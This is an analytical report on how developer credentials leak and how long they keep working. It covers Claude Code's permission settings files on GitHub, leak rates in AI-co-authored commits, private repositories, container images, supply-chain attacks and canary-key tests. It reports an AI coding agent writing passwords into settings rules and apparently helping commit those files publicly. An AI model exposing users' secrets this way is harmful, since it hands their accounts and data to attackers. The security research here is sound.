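Apiiro, which sells application security, searched GitHub for the file between 1 and 3 November 2026. It found 104,185 public copies, of which 1,122 (1.1%) contained at least one credential, according to the iTnews article *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. These copies held 1,379 distinct credentials, including 379 database passwords, 122 powerful Supabase keys, 43 logins for public servers and 23 AWS keys. Most belonged to individual developers, but the files also exposed 63 organisations, one of which had leaked the owner's password for the database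 of a medical-records app. Including older versions of the file, a related settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved chats with the agent raised the total to 2,539 credentials in 1,994 repositories.

Apiiro did not test whether the credentials worked, although one of the organisations it warned confirmed that its key was live. The company also ran two common scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed the same 215. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* attributes this to the way passwords appear in commands. A database password typed after `PGPASSWORD=` may be an ordinary word, with no prefix and low entropy. Totals from these two scanners will therefore be too low for this kind of file, and probably for other files that store commands.

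GitGuardian also counted credentials in this kind of file. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports 31,088 distinct credentials in 23,276 projects, of which 5,343 worked when GitGuardian detected them. Those working credentials alone are nearly four times the total in Apiiro's first count. The two counts differ mainly in the period they cover. Apiiro's first count covers files that were public during three days in November, while GitGuardian's covers everything users had uploaded since January 2025, including files they had since removed.

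The leaks were also falling by the time Apiiro looked. GitGuardian's monthly count peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October. Lakera, another security company, had given an earlier warning about the file that April, after looking at about 46,500 npm packages. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), 428 of the packages included the settings file, and 33 of those files contained live credentials. Lakera's warning may have led some developers to check their projects. GitGuardian says it doesn't know what changed and that Anthropic would have to answer that.

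Anthropic and GitGuardian disagree about how the files became public. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand and uploaded them, because Claude Code excludes the file from Git when it creates it. GitGuardian examined about 3,000 cases, and in all of them the credential was in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. This is good evidence that Claude Code wrote the rules, but it doesn't show who put the files into Git. Apiiro found that in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, Claude was named as co-author of a commit that changed the file. In those repositories the agent probably helped to commit the file, though the user may have asked it to commit everything in the folder.

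### Do commits made with Claude Code leak more?

GitGuardian found that commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked credentials at about twice the usual rate in 2025, 3.2% against 1.5%. It identified these commits by a line in the commit message that names Claude as co-author. There were 22 of them in January and 2.16 million in December. Over the year they made up 0.4% of public commits and contained 0.9% of the leaked credentials.

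SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) applied the finding to AI assistants in general, although GitGuardian had compared only Claude Code. It also repeated the 1.5% as the share of commits that leak something, when it is the number of credentials divided by the number of commits. The 3.2% seems to be the same kind of number, since GitGuardian's rounded shares imply about 258,000 credentials in about 7.8 million Claude Code commits, or 33 for every 1,000. A thousand commits would have a rate of 3.2% if one contained 32 credentials and the rest contained none. If both rates use the same measure, the comparison is still valid for the number of credentials, but it does not show how often commits leak.

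The yearly figure of 32 per 1,000 also doesn't fit GitGuardian's monthly figures. The monthly rate for Claude Code commits peaked at 31 credentials per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December. A yearly average can't be higher than the highest month, so 32 is impossible if the company calculated both in the same way.

The true average must have been well below the peak, because many of the commits came late in the year. December alone had 2.16 million of the roughly 7.8 million commits, at a rate of 13 per 1,000. Even if every other month had matched August's 31, the average would have been about 26. GitGuardian says the August peak was about 2.4 times the rate for commits without AI help, so that rate was about 13. By the monthly figures, Claude Code commits leaked at no more than about twice that rate over the year, and probably less. GitGuardian may have used a different set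 of commits for the yearly figure, but it doesn't say so.

By December the two rates were about the same, so GitGuardian's claim that Claude Code commits leak twice as much was out of date when published, at least for how people were using the tool by then.

Commit size may explain much of the earlier difference. From April 2025, the average Claude Code commit had about twice as many lines as other commits, and more lines leave more places for a credential. At the August peak, 2.4 times as many credentials in twice as many lines would be only about 1.2 times as many per line. This estimate is rough because a few enormous commits can distort an average. GitGuardian says in one place that the sizes had evened out by the end of the year, but in another that Claude Code commits remain larger.

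The remaining difference may also have causes other than Claude Code. People who took up a new coding agent in early 2025 were probably working on different projects from other developers, including many that needed API keys for AI services. Some were new to programming. GitGuardian did not adjust for these differences. Its comparison group probably also includes AI-assisted commits that lack the line naming the tool. A better test would follow the same developers before and after they started using Claude Code, or compare similar projects. GitGuardian had earlier reported that repositories using AI coding assistants leaked at a 40% higher rate, but that comparison has the same weakness.

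GitGuardian links the fall in the rate to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. The rate had already begun to fall after August, before the model was available. New users also made millions of commits during those months, and they may have worked differently from the early adopters. A better model may have helped, but the timing is weak evidence that it did.

The figures are more useful for estimating how many credentials these commits added to the total. The number of new credentials per year rose by about 7.3 million from 2024 to 2025. Claude Code commits contained about 258,000, so they account for less than 4% of the rise even if none of those credentials would have leaked without the tool. The effects of other assistants and of Claude Code commits without the co-author line are unknown.

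## How many sit in private repositories and build environments?

Few people outside a company can scan its private code. The main figure comes from GitGuardian, which found at least one hardcoded credential in 32.2% of internal repositories in 2025, compared with 5.6% of the public ones it monitored. GitGuardian doesn't explain in its methodology section how it chose the internal repositories. They presumably belong to its customers, since it has no obvious way to read other companies' private code on that scale.

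Sampling customers could bias the rate in either direction. A company may buy a scanner because it has just had a leak, and its first scan may go through years of Git history that nobody has checked, which would push the customers' rate above average. But customers have chosen to spend money on security, and the scanner has presumably led them to remove some credentials and block others, so companies that have never scanned their code may have a higher rate. GitGuardian also has a commercial interest in showing that private code needs scanning. The 32.2% is probably a reasonable guess for companies like its customers, but a poorer one for private repositories in general, which include many people's personal projects.

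GitGuardian attributes the gap between private and public code to carelessness. Developers assume that a credential in a closed repository does little harm, so they leave it there to remove later. Krause and colleagues' interviews make this believable, but the two percentages don't show it, because repository size could produce the same gap. Suppose that 1.5 in every 100 commits expose a credential, in private and public code alike, and that each commit is independent of the others. The chance that a repository with *n* commits contains at least one credential is then

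1 − 0.985ⁿ

If each commit had about a 1.5% chance of leaking a secret, the chance that a repository contained at least one would be about 6% with four commits and just over 32% with 26. Having six or seven times as many commits could therefore explain the whole gap between private and public repositories, even if their developers were equally careful. Real leaks cluster in certain projects, so the number of commits needed to produce the gap would be different, but a company's main repositories are probably much larger than the average public one. GitHub's push protection, which is on by default only for public repositories, would widen the gap further. GitGuardian doesn't give leak rates per commit or per line of code for private repositories, which would show how much of the gap is due to carelessness.

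The gap between private and public repositories seems to have narrowed slightly. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) put the private rate at eight times the public rate, and a talk by two of its researchers that year gave the rates as 35% for private repositories and 5% for public ones. The private rate has since fallen by about three percentage points, but this may only reflect the stricter filter for false alarms.

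A second set of customer data also suggests that most leaks stay inside companies. Among customers of GitGuardian's product for tracking programs' credentials, 17% of the problems it flagged were internal leaks and 5.2% were public ones. Another 15.6% were duplicates, where the same credential was kept in more than one place.

The 32.2% can't be compared with the similar share of developers who reported a leak to Krause and colleagues, because one developer may work on dozens of repositories.

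### Chat, tickets and documents

Employees also paste credentials into Slack messages, Jira tickets and Confluence documents. GitGuardian groups its findings into incidents, roughly one for each credential. In 2025, 68% of its customers' incidents were only in code, 4% were in both code and tools like these, and 28% were only in the tools, where a scan of code would miss them.

The 28% may be too low. The scanner can't find incidents in Slack for a customer that has connected only its code, and if GitGuardian included such customers in the total, the share for companies that scan both would be higher.

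The small overlap is more surprising, because one might expect a password in a chat message to be in the code as well. GitGuardian believes that many companies keep credentials out of their code by storing them in a vault (a protected store that programs query), but that employees then copy them into chat. That would explain the small overlap, but the two places may also contain different kinds of credential, such as people's logins in chat and programs' keys in code.

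GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the incidents outside code as critical, against 43.7% of those in code. In its summary, the company calls incidents outside code "13% more likely" to be critical, but the difference is 13 percentage points, so they are about 30% more likely. The company suggests that people share powerful credentials in chat while fixing urgent faults, whereas colleagues and automatic checks review most code. The reliability of this comparison depends on GitGuardian's own risk scale.

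### Servers left open to the internet

Private code sometimes becomes public by mistake or theft, as when attackers copied 28,000 repositories from the software company Red Hat's consulting business in 2025. GitGuardian also searched for self-hosted GitLab servers, which organisations run themselves, and Docker registries, which store container images, and found a large amount of private code on servers that anyone could read.

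For *Secrets At Sea*, Ferry and Valadon (2025) collected likely server addresses from public certificate logs and from Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. They then asked each server, without logging in, for a list of its projects or images. Of about 39,000 GitLab servers, 11,000 allowed this, and those servers held 67,000 repositories. They also found 4,500 open registries with 225,000 images. To limit the download, they took only the five latest versions of each image and skipped large layers, so they will have missed some credentials.

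The scan found 80,000 credentials, 57,000 on the GitLab servers and 23,000 in the registries. About 10,000 worked. GitGuardian broke down three types.

| Type of credential | GitLab: found | GitLab: live | Docker: found | Docker: live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts | 1,200 | 47% | 800 | 60% |
| Databases and other storage | 3,100 | 4% | 1,000 | 32% |
| Source-control services | 930 | 2% | 130 | 40% |
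| All types | 57,000 | 12% | 23,000 | 15% |

GitGuardian concludes that the closer a file is to running software, the more likely its credentials are to work. The three types support this, but together they include only about 1,560 of the 10,000 live credentials. Across all types, Docker and GitLab differ by only three percentage points.

The live rates are also minimums. Only 29,000 of the 80,000 credentials were tied to a known provider, and scanners can rarely test the others. If nearly all the live ones were in that group, about 35% of the credentials that GitGuardian could realistically test still worked. Ferry and Valadon report that 80% of the checks on database credentials failed because the databases were on internal networks. A person or program inside the company's network might be able to use many of the database passwords that the scan counted as not working.

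About 12% of the GitLab repositories and 18% of the Docker images contained at least one credential. There were more affected images (41,200) than credentials in them, probably because successive versions of an image contain the same files. GitGuardian says these rates are three to four times the rate for public GitHub. That is about right for the images, but the GitLab rate is only about twice public GitHub's 5.6%. In the report's summary, GitGuardian instead says the credentials were three to four times more likely to be valid.

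GitGuardian says that 60% of the registries leaked credentials, but 2,269 out of 4,500 is 50%. It also says that 10% of all 39,000 GitLab servers leaked credentials. Of the 11,000 servers that anyone could read, 36% leaked them.

The GitLab scan is a useful check on the 32.2% because these servers did not belong to a scanner's customers. GitGuardian describes the servers as open unintentionally, and confidentiality notices in some of the code support that, but the owners included universities and software developers, some of whom may publish code on purpose. The 12% therefore probably mixes private projects with deliberately public ones, which may partly explain why it is lower. Even so, the scan found about one live credential for every ten repositories, whereas Marshall found about one for every 320 on GitLab's public site. The scans used different tools, but that is unlikely to explain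 a thirtyfold difference.

Another sample of private code came from the August 2025 "s1ngularity" attack on Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects. The attackers used stolen credentials to make private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 of these repositories and found 82,901 credentials in them, nearly eight per repository. SecurityWeek's *Over 6,700 Private Repositories Made Public in Nx Supply Chain Attack* gives a lower repository count, from the cloud-security company Wiz. The average can't be compared with the 32.2%, because it could come from a few repositories with hundreds of credentials each. But it suggests that private code outside GitGuardian's customer base also contains many credentials.

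### Container images

Anyone can download the images on Docker Hub, the largest public registry, so researchers have studied images more than any other part of the build environment.

Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, scanned 337,171 images from Docker Hub and from privately run registries that anyone could read. They searched for private keys and for API credentials with recognisable formats, then filtered out test keys and examples, including the most common match, an example AWS key from a library's documentation that appeared 291,949 times. After filtering, 8.5% of the images still contained a credential. They found 52,107 distinct private keys and 3,158 API credentials. About 95% of the keys and 90% of the API credentials appeared only in images from a single owner, as one would expect of real credentials.

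Dahlmanns and colleagues did not log in with any of the API credentials, for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how many worked. Private keys can be checked without logging in, because a server shows its public key to anyone who connects, and a researcher can compare it with the public halves of the leaked keys. They found 740 of the leaked keys in use on 275,269 machines. Most of the private keys got into the images through commands run during the build, some of which generate new keys. Everyone who runs such an image without replacing the key ends up with the same one.

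Their comparison of public and private images contradicts GitGuardian's finding that private code is worse. They found credentials in 9.0% of images from Docker Hub and 6.3% of images from privately run registries, and suggest that people who can run a registry may understand security better. The difference may also come from sampling. To avoid overloading the private registries, the researchers downloaded only about half of the layers there, chosen at random, so they must have missed some credentials. Ferry and Valadon found credentials in 18% of images from privately run registries, but their scanner also looked for passwords and other generic credentials, which made up 14,000 of the 23,000 it found. The evidence doesn't show that private registries are safer.

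Counts for container images also depend heavily on how carefully someone checks the results. Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, scanned 52,895 images, chosen by how often people download them or other images built on them. TruffleHog flagged a credential in 76.9% of the images and produced 4.9 million findings in all. They examined a random sample of 1,100 findings by hand, and three looked like real credentials: a key for a program's account, a server's private key and an access token that an application had written to its log. About 60% of the sample were package checksums and operating-system data.

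Three out of 1,100 is about 0.3%. Applied to all 4.9 million findings, that rate would give about 13,000 plausible credentials, with a sampling error range of about 5,000 to 40,000. TruffleHog marked 2,209 findings as live. Both numbers count findings, so a key that many images inherit from a common base is counted once per image. TruffleHog flagged 86.9% of Docker Hub's official images and 76.9% of those from other users, but the higher rate is not in itself alarming because most of the findings appear to be false.

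In *Containers Don't Keep Secrets*, Pagani and Ivanov (2026) of the security company Binarly looked for container images whose credentials would do the most damage. They chose more than 90,000 Docker Hub accounts, including those of large companies and their developers, and scanned every version of each image, including deleted files that survived in earlier layers. The scan found 98,816 candidate credentials with a recognisable format, more than half of them in seven files of application data. They tested the types for which they had written a check, and 199 credentials worked. Of these, 81 were for AI services, mostly OpenAI and the model-hosting site Hugging Face.

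GitGuardian's 2025 report, by contrast, claims more than 100,000 valid credentials on Docker Hub, about 500 times as many. Docker Hub has more than 12 million repositories, and Pagani and Ivanov scanned only selected accounts. They also didn't test every type of credential, and some of those GitGuardian found may have stopped working by 2026. All of these differences would make Pagani and Ivanov's count lower, but it is hard to tell whether they explain the whole gap. Their figure of 199 includes only credentials they could confirm, so it is a poor estimate of the total.

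Pagani and Ivanov also searched the internet for leaked private keys and found 583 on about 200,000 machines. Two of those keys, which manufacturers had put in home internet equipment, were on about 80,000 of the machines. The number of machines is therefore a poor measure of how many developers leaked a key, and the same is probably true of the 275,269 in the earlier study.

Their most useful finding about build environments is that builds can leak working tokens that a later live test will miss. A GitLab job receives a temporary token that works while the job runs, and some builds accidentally copy it into the image, for example in a Git settings file. If the job publishes the image before it finishes, the token is public while it still works. A researcher who tests it a month later will find that it no longer works and leave it out of the count, although anyone watching for new images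 could have used it. Each new build can leak a fresh token in the same way.

### Build output and logs

Some credentials first become readable in the finished product, such as keys that the build puts into a website's JavaScript. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) cites a December 2025 scan by the security company Intruder, which found about 42,000 exposed tokens of 334 types in the JavaScript of about 5 million web applications, or roughly one for every 120 applications. The paper calls this a lower bound, presumably because no set of patterns covers every credential. But a count of tokens can also overstate the harm, because some keys in web pages, like the Maps keys that Truffle Security excluded, are meant to be public.

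The rate may be higher for other packaged software. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* cites work by Shi and colleagues, who found 84,491 credential leaks in 413,775 mini-apps (small programs that run inside a larger app such as WeChat), or about one for every five. However, these leaks may be quite different from the tokens in Intruder's scan.

Build logs are the least measured part of the build environment. No academic study seems to have counted the credentials in them, as Dahlmanns and colleagues did for images. The evidence consists mainly of single cases, such as that of the developer whom Krause and colleagues interviewed. The largest known case was deliberate. In 2025, attackers tampered with tj-actions/changed-files, a ready-made step for GitHub workflows, so that projects using it printed their credentials to public logs, according to NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes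 research and courses on the identities that programs use. The attack shows that any code that runs in a job can reach the job's credentials, but it doesn't show how often credentials get into logs by accident.

### What two attacks revealed about developers' machines

Researchers can't normally search other people's computers for credentials. In 2025, attackers searched thousands of machines and left the results in public GitHub repositories, where security companies analysed them. The results are relevant to coding agents because, as Ganesan (2026) notes in *Agent Authenticator*, agents in practice inherit whatever credentials are in a developer's environment.

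The first set comes from the s1ngularity attack in August and the second from Shai-Hulud 2 in November. The table uses GitGuardian's counts for both.

| | s1ngularity | Shai-Hulud 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,079 | 6,943 |
| Credentials | 2,349 | 33,185 |
| Credentials per machine | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Live when tested | more than 1,100 | 3,760 |
| Live credentials per machine | about 1.0 | about 0.5 |

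The machines in the two sets were different. About 85% of the s1ngularity victims used macOS, according to NHI Mgmt Group, so most of them were probably developers on their own laptops. GitGuardian counted 59% of the Shai-Hulud 2 machines as runners, although it presents the data as a picture of the developer's workstation. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) puts developers' machines at only 23% of the infections and reports that most of the machines ran Linux. GitGuardian and Wiz presumably sorted the machines by different rules, but runners or other servers are the majority in both counts.

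GitGuardian also says that about 30% of the Shai-Hulud 2 machines held more than ten credentials and 5% held over 100. These counts must include some credentials more than once. Five per cent of the 6,943 machines is 347, and with at least 101 credentials each they would hold at least 35,047, more than the 33,185 unique credentials in the whole set. The machines with between 11 and 100 would add at least another 19,000.

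This could have happened because the same credential was on many machines, as when all of a company's runners load the same settings, or because GitGuardian counted every copy on a machine. In its first analysis of the attack, GitGuardian reported that each live credential appeared in about eight places on average. A machine with 13 credentials in eight places each would have 104 copies. In the later report, GitGuardian wrote that the eight places were on the same machine, but it didn't specify this in the first analysis, where it described GitHub tokens that recurred across many of the attackers' repositories. According to Wiz, build jobs may also have published identical data several times.

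The totals still show that the machines held an average of between 4.8 and about 42 different credentials each. The lower limit follows from every unique credential being on at least one machine, and the upper limit from there being 294,842 copies in all. The true average is probably much closer to the lower limit, given how often the copies repeat. GitGuardian's figure doesn't mean that one machine in 20 holds over 100 credentials, although a few machines probably did hold that many.

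Wiz studied the same attack and found up to 400,000 distinct values in the files the attackers had left, but the attackers' scanner had confirmed only about 2.5% of them, or about 10,000. More than half of those were JSON Web Tokens, signed tokens that often expire quickly, and only 25 of these tokens still worked on 1 December. Excluding the JSON Web Tokens leaves fewer than 5,000 confirmed credentials, not far from GitGuardian's 3,760. GitGuardian thinks its count would have been higher at the time of the theft, because owners had revoked some credentials before it tested them.

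The live rate is higher in the s1ngularity data, at about 47% against 11% in Shai-Hulud 2. Most of the s1ngularity credentials were GitHub tokens, which are easy to test, whereas Shai-Hulud 2 includes many passwords and other generic strings. GitHub tokens were also the largest group of live credentials in Shai-Hulud 2, at 1,071 of the 3,760, but they accounted for only 260 of 543,699 in the public code that Truffle Security scanned. Developers seem to keep GitHub tokens on their machines much more often than they publish them, though push protection also lowers the public number. The attackers' method exaggerated the contrast somewhat, because they needed a working GitHub token to upload what they had stolen.

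The averages also leave out machines with no detected credentials. GitGuardian (2025) listed 1,346 repositories from the s1ngularity attack, of which 1,079 contained a credential. If each repository represents one machine, about a fifth of the machines had no credential that GitGuardian could recognise, and the average falls from 2.2 credentials per machine to about 1.7.

Both attacks worked through JavaScript packages, so developers who write only in other languages had little chance of being in the sample. Even among JavaScript users, two packages accounted for more than 60% of the Shai-Hulud 2 infections, according to Wiz, so the data describe the users of those packages best. Companies that delay new versions of packages or stop them from running code at installation would mostly have escaped, and they may also be more careful with credentials. But the victims weren't all hobbyists or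 small firms. Entro's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* links the stolen data to 1,195 organisations.

The attacks also missed credentials on the machines they reached. Shai-Hulud 2's code for collecting credentials from cloud accounts almost always found nothing, which Wiz attributes to a programming error. GitGuardian says the attackers didn't search the folders where AI agents keep their memory or the temporary files of code editors, and it believes the real number of credentials per machine is "almost certainly higher". That seems likely for these machines, but the average developer's machine doesn't necessarily hold more credentials than these did.

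## How long do leaked credentials keep working?

The counts of live credentials so far come from testing each credential once. To measure how long credentials keep working, GitGuardian, Truffle Security and a group of academic researchers have retested credentials over periods from five days to more than three years.

### Testing the same credentials again

The longest study, by GitGuardian, follows credentials from public GitHub commits that the company confirmed were working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% in January 2026.

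These are shares of the credentials that worked when they were found, not of everything that leaked in 2022. GitGuardian (2025) left out this distinction in a press release, which gave 70% as the share of secrets leaked in 2022 that were still active, and the summary of its 2026 report has a similar line. The share of all leaks must be much lower, because many credentials no longer work on the day a scanner finds them. If 8.8% of the 2022 leaks worked when found, as with the credentials in MCP configuration files in 2025, then 88 of every 1,000 would have worked at first and about 56 of the 1,000 (under 6%) would still have worked in January 2026.

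The last two readings give a rough half-life, the time it takes for half of the credentials that still work to stop working. If the rate of loss stays constant, it is

ln 2 / ln(70 / 64) ≈ 7.7 years

or about eight years. Several things make this estimate rough. "Nearly 70%" and "over 64%" mean that the true loss was a little smaller than six points, so the half-life at that rate would be longer. With 69.5% and 64.5%, for example, it would be more than nine years. The rate also hasn't been constant. The group lost its first 30% in two to three years, which corresponds to a half-life of only four to six years, so the loss seems to be slowing down. GitGuardian doesn't say how many credentials are in the group or which services they are for. Finally, eight years is the half-life of the credentials that are left. At the same rate, half of the original group would have stopped working by about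 the end of 2028, some six years after the leaks.

Leon's *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked* reports on 10,000 live credentials that Truffle Security collected as developers committed them to public GitHub repositories between 28 September and 17 October 2023. The company tested each one daily for 31 days, and 74% still worked at the end. Owners who revoked a credential most often did so in the first three days. The word "never" in the title goes further than the data, because the tests stopped after a month.

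Truffle Security's figures are hard to reconcile with GitGuardian's. If the two companies had followed similar credentials, about 26% would have stopped working in the first month and only another four percentage points in the next two years or so, yet GitGuardian's group lost about six points in 2025 alone. GitGuardian has also reported that over 91% of leaked credentials were still valid five days after it alerted the owners, which suggests that they stopped working more slowly at first than Truffle Security found. The samples probably contain different types of credential. GitGuardian may also have confirmed some of its 2022 group a while after the leak, when the quickest owners had already acted.

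Truffle Security ran a longer test on the more than 22,000 live credentials that it found on GitLab and Bitbucket in autumn 2025. Six months later, 80.9% still worked. This isn't directly comparable with the 74% after one month, because the sample was different. Developers had committed these credentials over 16 years, and a scan on a single day mostly finds long-lasting ones, because a key that works for ten years can be found on far more days than one that works for a week. Truffle Security had also reported the credentials to their owners and to partners to get them revoked. This may be why nearly a fifth stopped working in six months, a much faster loss than GitGuardian measured in 2025.

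*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched an archive of page loads from about 10 million websites in September 2025 and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services. Older copies of the same pages showed that the credentials had been public for 12 months on average and for up to 60 months, which was as far back as the researchers looked. The average is hard to interpret as an estimate of typical exposure. It is biased upward because it leaves out credentials that owners had already removed, and downward because it counts only up to September 2025, when all 1,748 were still exposed.

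Demir and colleagues then emailed the owners and kept testing. Of the 1,175 credentials they confirmed as working on the first day, 865 still worked after 14 days and 660 after 172 days.

| Credentials | Time since first test | Still working |
|---|---|---|
| Public GitHub, after an alert to the owner | 5 days | over 91% |
| Websites, after an email to the owner | 14 days | 74% |
| Public GitHub, new leaks in autumn 2023 | 31 days | 74% |
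| Websites, after an email to the owner | 172 days | 56% |
| GitLab and Bitbucket, leaks of all ages | 6 months | 80.9% |
| Public GitHub, found working in 2022 | 2 to 3 years | nearly 70% |
| Public GitHub, found working in 2022 | 3 to 4 years | over 64% |

In every study, more than half of the credentials still worked when the study ended. The rows don't form a single curve, because each study started with a different set of credentials.

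A key counted as "still working" may also no longer be able to do any harm. Truffle Security's scanner tests an AWS key by looking up which account it belongs to, and AWS allows that lookup even if the account's owner has blocked the key from doing anything else. Demir and colleagues used the same check.

### Why owners leave credentials working

GitGuardian gives two broad explanations for why leaked credentials keep working. Either the organisation doesn't know about the leak, or it knows and lacks the people, procedures or urgency to deal with it.

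Owners plausibly don't know about credentials leaked in somebody's personal repository, and outsiders who try to warn them often fail. Demir and colleagues sent 9,746 emails to the standard contact addresses of the affected organisations, and 58% bounced. Deleting a repository can also make the owner harder to identify, and a security team that learns of the leak later can't see which key to revoke.

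Owners who do know may be afraid of breaking something. The same key may be in a build system, several repositories and a container image, and a supplier may have a copy. Anything still using the key when it is revoked stops working. According to GitGuardian, many teams do nothing because that doesn't break anything. The developer who leaked a key may also lack permission to revoke it, for example if it belongs to a program's account that another team runs. Some older systems can't use credentials that expire by themselves, so the team would have to repeat the work at every rotation.

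Some owners leave a leaked credential active because they think it is harmless. Demir and colleagues found a GitHub token belonging to a developer of firmware for radio transmitters used in drones and toys. The developer knew that the token was exposed but believed it could only read public repositories. After checking, the developer found that it had full access and revoked it. Other credentials may belong to projects that nobody uses any more, so their owners have little reason to act, although an abandoned cloud account can still incur charges.

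It isn't clear how much each of these reasons matters. Truffle Security found no attempt at a fix in 63.7% of cases, but the Git history looks the same whether the owner never noticed the leak or was afraid to touch the key. Demir and colleagues suggest similar reasons without testing them. GitGuardian sells tools for managing credentials, so it has an interest in describing this as a management problem. A survey of owners whose credentials still work would help, but people who don't answer warnings probably wouldn't answer a survey.

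### Deleting the file instead

Many owners remove a leaked credential from public view but leave it working. Leon reports that more than half of the credentials developers took down from GitHub during the 31 days were still live.

Demir and colleagues saw the same thing. Within 14 days of their emails, the number of credentials on the web pages fell by 50%, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%. Owners revoked 122 AWS credentials (55%), but only one each for the messaging service Telegram and the link-shortening service Bitly. By day 172 the number of credentials on the pages had risen again to 1,019. The researchers think developers put credentials back by accident, perhaps when they published a new version of the site, since the number of working credentials kept falling over the same months.

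GitGuardian calls a credential that its owner has hidden but not revoked a "zombie leak". It randomly sampled 5,000 repositories where the credential had disappeared within five days of the alert. Owners had deleted or made private 71.8% of the repositories, and the other 28.2% were still public. GitGuardian didn't report how many of the credentials still worked and says it can only speculate about how common zombie leaks are, so Leon's figure is better evidence of that.

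On GitLab and Bitbucket, 63.7% of repository owners had done nothing about the leak, and 33% had overwritten the file, which was the most common failed fix. Another 2.3% had deleted the repository or made it private, and 0.9% had rewritten its history. In 5.9% of repositories, credentials leaked again, and in some of these, developers switched several times between a hardcoded key and an environment variable. Including this 5.9%, the shares add up to more than 100%, so some repositories must be in more than one category.

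Even CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, can be slow to revoke leaked credentials. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in May that an employee of Nightwing, a US government contractor, had kept a public repository called "Private CISA" since November 2025. The GitHub account went offline shortly after KrebsOnSecurity and the security company Seralys warned CISA, but the AWS keys in the repository worked for another 48 hours.

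### Private keys and automatic expiry

If the owner doesn't revoke a leaked credential, an expiry date could still limit how long it works. The certificates that websites use for encrypted connections are a good test of this, because each has a private key and an expiry date. Anyone who has the private key and can intercept a visitor's traffic can pose as the website, but only while the certificate is valid.

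*Private Key Leaks in the Wild* (Ferry, Valadon and colleagues, 2026) describes the joint study by GitGuardian and Google. The researchers started with 945,560 distinct private keys leaked since 2021 in public GitHub commits and Docker Hub images. They looked for the public half of each key among the certificates in Google's copy of the public logs, and matched 42,690 keys to 139,767 certificates. Most of the other keys probably had different uses, such as logging in to servers.

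Using the dates of the GitHub commits, the researchers counted 23,985 certificates whose key had leaked before the certificate expired. The paper describes these as valid at the time of the leak, but its rule also includes certificates issued later for keys that were already public. Each year from 2021 to 2024 accounted for between 4,400 and 5,700 of them. On 12 September 2025, 3,715 of the 23,985 (about 15%) were still valid. Including keys from Docker Hub, 4,972 certificates were still valid, and they used 2,622 private keys between them.

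About 85% of the exposed certificates were no longer valid, almost all because they had expired. The researchers found only 80 that had been revoked, and only three of those were recorded as revoked because of a compromised key. In about a fifth of the cases they checked offline, the website was already using a different certificate, so the owner had replaced the leaked one without revoking it. An attacker could have kept using the old certificate until it expired.

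An expiry date is useful only if the owner also changes the key. When owners renewed a certificate and kept the same key, the new certificate was exposed from its first day. One leaked key had 4,614 certificates over three years. The slides for *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, by Boneff, Ferry and colleagues, report that 43% of the keys from GitHub that still had a valid certificate in September 2025 had leaked before 2025. About 20% had been public for two years or more.

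The researchers also sent the owners more than 4,300 warning emails and received 54 replies. Of the companies they had identified with near certainty, 36% answered. In response to three of their nine bug bounty reports, they were asked to prove that a leaked private key does any harm. In a reply shown in the slides, one owner closed the case as a "historical exposure" because the key was no longer in use on any live service. But the key could still be misused unless its certificate had expired or been revoked. The researchers eventually reported 2,193 certificates to the nine authorities that had issued them, and the authorities revoked most within 48 hours.

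In January 2026, the researchers looked up the 2,622 certificates again, one per key. By then 58% had expired and 18.5% were on record as revoked. Another 3%, or 84 certificates, were still valid, and most of the rest were missing from the database. GitGuardian (2026) describes the result as "97% remediation", which seems to count everything except those 84. The paper reports another 78 valid certificates among those missing from the database, so at least 6% were still valid. Most of the 97% had expired, which happens whether or not anyone acts on the warning. GitGuardian's annual report says that all the keys and certificates were eventually revoked, but the paper contradicts this.

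The study is still good evidence for giving credentials expiry dates. About 15% of the exposed certificates were still valid when counted, compared with over 64% of GitGuardian's working credentials from 2022, many of which presumably had no expiry date. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because the certificates leaked at various times up to 2025, and websites have to renew their certificates or visitors will see a warning. API keys have no such deadline unless the provider sets one.

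### How quickly someone uses a planted key

A credential that works for years is only dangerous if someone finds it. To measure how soon that happens, researchers publish a canary key, a real credential with no useful permissions that triggers an alert whenever anyone tries it. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024) lists examples of these experiments going back to 2020. Somebody usually tries the key within minutes, as in Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*.

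The most detailed recent test on GitHub is *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) by Codatus, which is developing a tool to warn companies about changes in their repository settings. In June 2026, Codatus put an AWS key in each of 75 private repositories, then made each repository public for one of five durations, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories per duration. The earliest use of a key came after six minutes, and most first uses came after about eight. No outsider reached any of the repositories that were public for only 60 seconds.

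Outsiders used the keys 139 times. One operation accounted for 126 of these uses and only checked that the keys worked. Another eight came from a machine running TruffleHog. Only five uses, all from one machine, went further and listed the servers and database tables in the account. If "misuse" means trying to do something with the account, it occurred in just two of the 75 repositories. The SANS Internet Storm Center saw a similar pattern with keys planted on GitHub. Alerts arrived within minutes, but almost all of the attempts came from a single company. The time to first use therefore makes damage seem to come sooner than it does, though someone who only checks keys may be collecting them to sell or use later.

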